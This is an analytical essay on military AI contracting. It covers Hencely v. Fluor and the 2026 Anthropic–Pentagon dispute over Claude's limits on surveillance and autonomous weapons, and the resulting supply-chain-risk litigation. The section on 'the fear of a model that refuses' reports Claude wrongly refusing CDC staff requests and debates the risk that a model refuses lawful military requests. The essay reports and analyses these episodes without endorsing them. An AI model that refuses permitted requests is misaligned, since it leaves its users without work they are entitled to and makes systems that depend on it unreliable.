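In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered lasting injuries when he confronted a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, and the Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract and the base's rules required. Hencely sued Fluor, but a lower court blocked the case on the ground that it arose from combat. The justices voted six to three to let it proceed, because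 the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

The majority also explained that *Boyle* generally does not protect a contractor that sold the government a stock model, or whose specification did not address the feature that caused the harm. A company that sells the military the same language model it sells to everyone else may therefore find it hard to argue that the government chose the design. It would then carry more legal risk just as the "any lawful use" clause takes away its right to forbid risky uses. It might respond by improving its safeguards, raising its price or demanding that the government cover its losses.

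The decision also means that a buyer who writes a value into a contract may strengthen the contractor's legal reason to respect it, as well as the commercial one. If a contract requires 3,000 trials for civilian errors and the contractor runs only 300, it has disobeyed the government's instructions and, after *Hencely*, cannot rely on the combat setting alone to block a claim. If the Pentagon never asked for the trials, the contractor has not disobeyed any such instruction.

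Civilians abroad may gain little from this. *Hencely* was about an American soldier and a badly supervised worker, and the majority did not discuss *Koohi*. The families in *Koohi* objected to an attack the ship's crew had decided to make, and courts may still treat a similar claim as a challenge to a military decision. A claim that a hidden software fault misled the crew would be harder to classify. The victims would also need evidence about software and contracts that the government may keep secret. Toh and Ayoub write that civilians harmed by American military action generally have little recourse beyond ad hoc compensation.

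Justice Samuel Alito, for the three dissenters, argued that state injury law should not intrude on combat operations at all. A trial might require courts to examine how the military weighed the risks of employing the bomber, and could force soldiers to give evidence about sensitive matters. He also feared that liability would make contractors less useful to the military. These problems are real, and would probably be worse in a case about targeting software, where the evidence would include intelligence on the people the military was trying to kill.

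Congress could change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) describes several options, including protecting contractors from lawsuits over combat activities generally, or protecting only those that followed specific government directions. The narrower protection would still give contractors a legal reason to honour the safety terms they have signed. Under the broader one, a contractor that cut short its civilian-error tests would face little risk of penalty from anyone except the buyer.

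## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If the Pentagon can shape AI through its contract terms, a supplier that wants to keep its own limits must be willing to refuse a contract. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by trying to stop its staff and contractors from using the company's products. The lawsuits that followed made public the two sides' emails and threats, and Anthropic's estimate of its potential losses. This is unusually good public evidence of what a company will risk for a stated value, but one case cannot show how other suppliers would behave.

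### Two limits on the use of Claude

The main facts come from the Northern District of California's judgment in one of those lawsuits, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

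Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms banned two military uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not enforce the terms technically or see what the military asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January 2026 memo extended this demand to every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

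Anthropic defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. Its objection to surveillance was partly about the law, which it thought legislators had written without AI in mind. Suppose the law lets an agency buy location records for ten million people. A team of analysts could study only a few hundred people a month, so most would keep some privacy in practice. A language model could profile all ten million under the same law. Better models would weaken Anthropic's argument about weapons but strengthen its argument about surveillance.

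### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its limits.

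Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this ban.

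On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page analysis behind one of the designations. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

### The fear of a model that refuses

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know what a piece of equipment will do. Suppose an air defence system sends a model 1,000 urgent questions during a war, and the model wrongly refuses one in 10,000. The chance of at least one refusal is about 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a single refusal as a missile approaches could kill a ship's crew. When the case reached an appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to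 engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The Pentagon could point to some warning signs. Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A crew with seconds to act would not have time for that call.

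AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect both to become part of military systems and to keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

The Northern District of California found much of this evidence weak. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say over operations beyond its usage terms. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

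These findings are stronger evidence against the risk of interference than against the risk of refusal. A model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it months earlier, even if the developer does nothing at the time. The Pentagon tests each new model with realistic prompts before using it, but a test can easily miss a refusal that happens once in 10,000 requests. The reported evidence also covers only particular episodes, not how often the military version of Claude or its rivals refused lawful requests. Without those figures, nobody can say whether replacing Claude made a refusal less likely.

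Even a well-founded fear of refusals would not explain why the Pentagon did more than end the contract. Its lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not adequately address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. The California court replied that existing rules seemed to deal with subcontractors, and that Michael's analysis had not mentioned the problem.

### Why the courts disagreed

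Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

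Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined Katsas's majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
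| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
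| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Most of the disagreement about the designations comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin held that section 3252 targets covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Washington majority read "manipulate" more broadly. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which changes how the product works, and the majority thought Anthropic's reason was irrelevant. Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

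The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought courts should resolve ambiguities in the 2018 act in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Henderson thought Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

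The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording does not explain. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under these restrictions for two years and had praised its product. The Pentagon first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". The Washington majority considered much the same events but found that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's advocacy, had led to the exclusion. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also judging the much wider bans of 27 February, which are harder to explain as a response to a contract dispute, though she found the designation itself retaliatory too.

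The majority's view of the contract dispute is plausible, since the Pentagon would probably not have excluded a critic that accepted its terms. Lin's view is also plausible, because Anthropic might have lost only the contract if it had refused quietly. A company can lose business for refusing a term and be penalised further for explaining the refusal in public.

The Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to treat training a model to refuse certain tasks as a security risk, even when the supplier is open about it. Such training is one of the main ways to build values into military AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also be a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. An AI supplier might now train fewer limits into its military models, or decide not to sell to the military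 at all.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by 20 November. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

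### What rivals accepted

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that covered all lawful uses. The federal court for the Northern District of California describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor and had just won the work he had refused.

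Google's contract covers nearly the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but gives much weaker protection. Legal experts interviewed by Nolan said its wording does not bind the Pentagon. If government lawyers approved a programme that used a model to profile millions of Americans, by their reading the Pentagon could run it under Google's contract without breaching it, whereas running it on Claude would breach Anthropic's terms. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also accepted lawful-use terms.

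Rivals quickly offered their models for defence and classified work, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. Anthropic also lost some civilian business. A partner that had been paying it several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The Pentagon found it harder to do without Claude than Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggested. CNBC reported that it kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms banned developing weapons and managing battles. However, RedState reports that Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have meant the stricter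 terms for ordinary commercial customers, including many contractors.

If all the leading AI companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to override them by law. But each company could win work by accepting the Pentagon's terms when a rival refused them. In the example based on Askell and colleagues' work, a company that skimps on safety gains the most when its rival is careful, and OpenAI was in a similar position on 27 February.

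Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their public support may have carried some professional risk, but it did not stop either company from supplying the Pentagon.

### Whom the limits protected

The two limits covered only some of the people whom military AI can harm. The surveillance ban protected only Americans, so the military could still use Claude to analyse intelligence about people in other countries. The weapons ban did not apply when an officer approved the target. Anthropic's terms therefore allowed Claude to rank targets in Iran, which Military Times reported it did. Neither limit was designed to prevent a mistake like the one at the school in Minab.

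Even the people the limits covered may have gained little, since the Pentagon could turn to a company with looser terms. Anthropic's refusal did bring the two uses into public debate, and it may be one reason Google's contract mentions them. But Google had its own history with the subject, and nothing published so far shows that the refusal changed the contract's wording.

### What the refusal cost

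Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. The contract was worth at most $200m over two years, or about $100m a year, while Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 was running at about $14bn a year. The loss would therefore have been at most about 0.7% of revenue. If that had been the only cost, the refusal would have been only modest evidence of principle, much like Google's decision to give up Project Maven in 2018.

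In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the government's full measures, including the ban, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, but the federal court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had not rebutted the estimate. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

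Hegseth had threatened most of this three days before the deadline, so Anthropic knew that it was risking more than one contract. If it saw a 50% chance that the full ban would take effect and cost it $3bn, its expected loss was $1.5bn, or 15 times the contract's yearly ceiling. The expected loss would be smaller if Anthropic thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that a court would stop him. But few companies have taken a comparable risk over a usage restriction, and Anthropic's decision to do so is the best evidence in the case that its limits were a priority in practice as well as in its statements.

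In the same month, however, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. A pause would have affected the whole company, whereas the two limits mainly affected one customer and its suppliers. A company's willingness to accept losses for one value is a poor guide to whether it will do so for another.

### Whether the refusal paid

The refusal may also have earned Anthropic some money. If it attracted enough other customers to raise revenue by 1%, the extra $140m a year would more than replace the Pentagon contract. Recovering a $3bn loss would take an increase of about 21%. People boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal had a reason to switch to Anthropic. A reputation for principle may also help Anthropic hire engineers who dislike military work.

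Anthropic grew after the refusal. Government lawyers cited April and June reports of its rising revenue as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation. Lin gave this little weight, because by then she had suspended most of the measures. The exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force, but Steptoe notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion widely.

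Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3bn on 19 November in the largest stock market listing to date, less than two months after losing in Washington. It also reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion had cost it billions in lost business. Both can be true, since a company can lose billions in one market while growing faster in others.

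None of this shows that the refusal caused the growth. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a powerful model that several government agencies wanted for cybersecurity, and customers may have come for its products whatever they thought of its politics. Researchers could test this better by comparing how many new customers and job applicants Anthropic and its rivals attracted in the weeks before and after 27 February, or by asking new customers why they chose Anthropic. Even a sudden rise might fade once the dispute left the news.

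A traditional defence contractor could not expect to recover in this way. If a company with the same $14bn in revenue earned 90% of it from the Pentagon, a similar ban would cost it $12.6bn a year, and it would have few other customers to impress. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. Henderson thought the Washington ruling would leave contractors to choose between accepting the defence secretary's demands and risking being designated a national security threat. Anthropic could keep raising money while its lawyers fought two cases for more than eight months, but a start-up with one main customer might not survive long enough to win.
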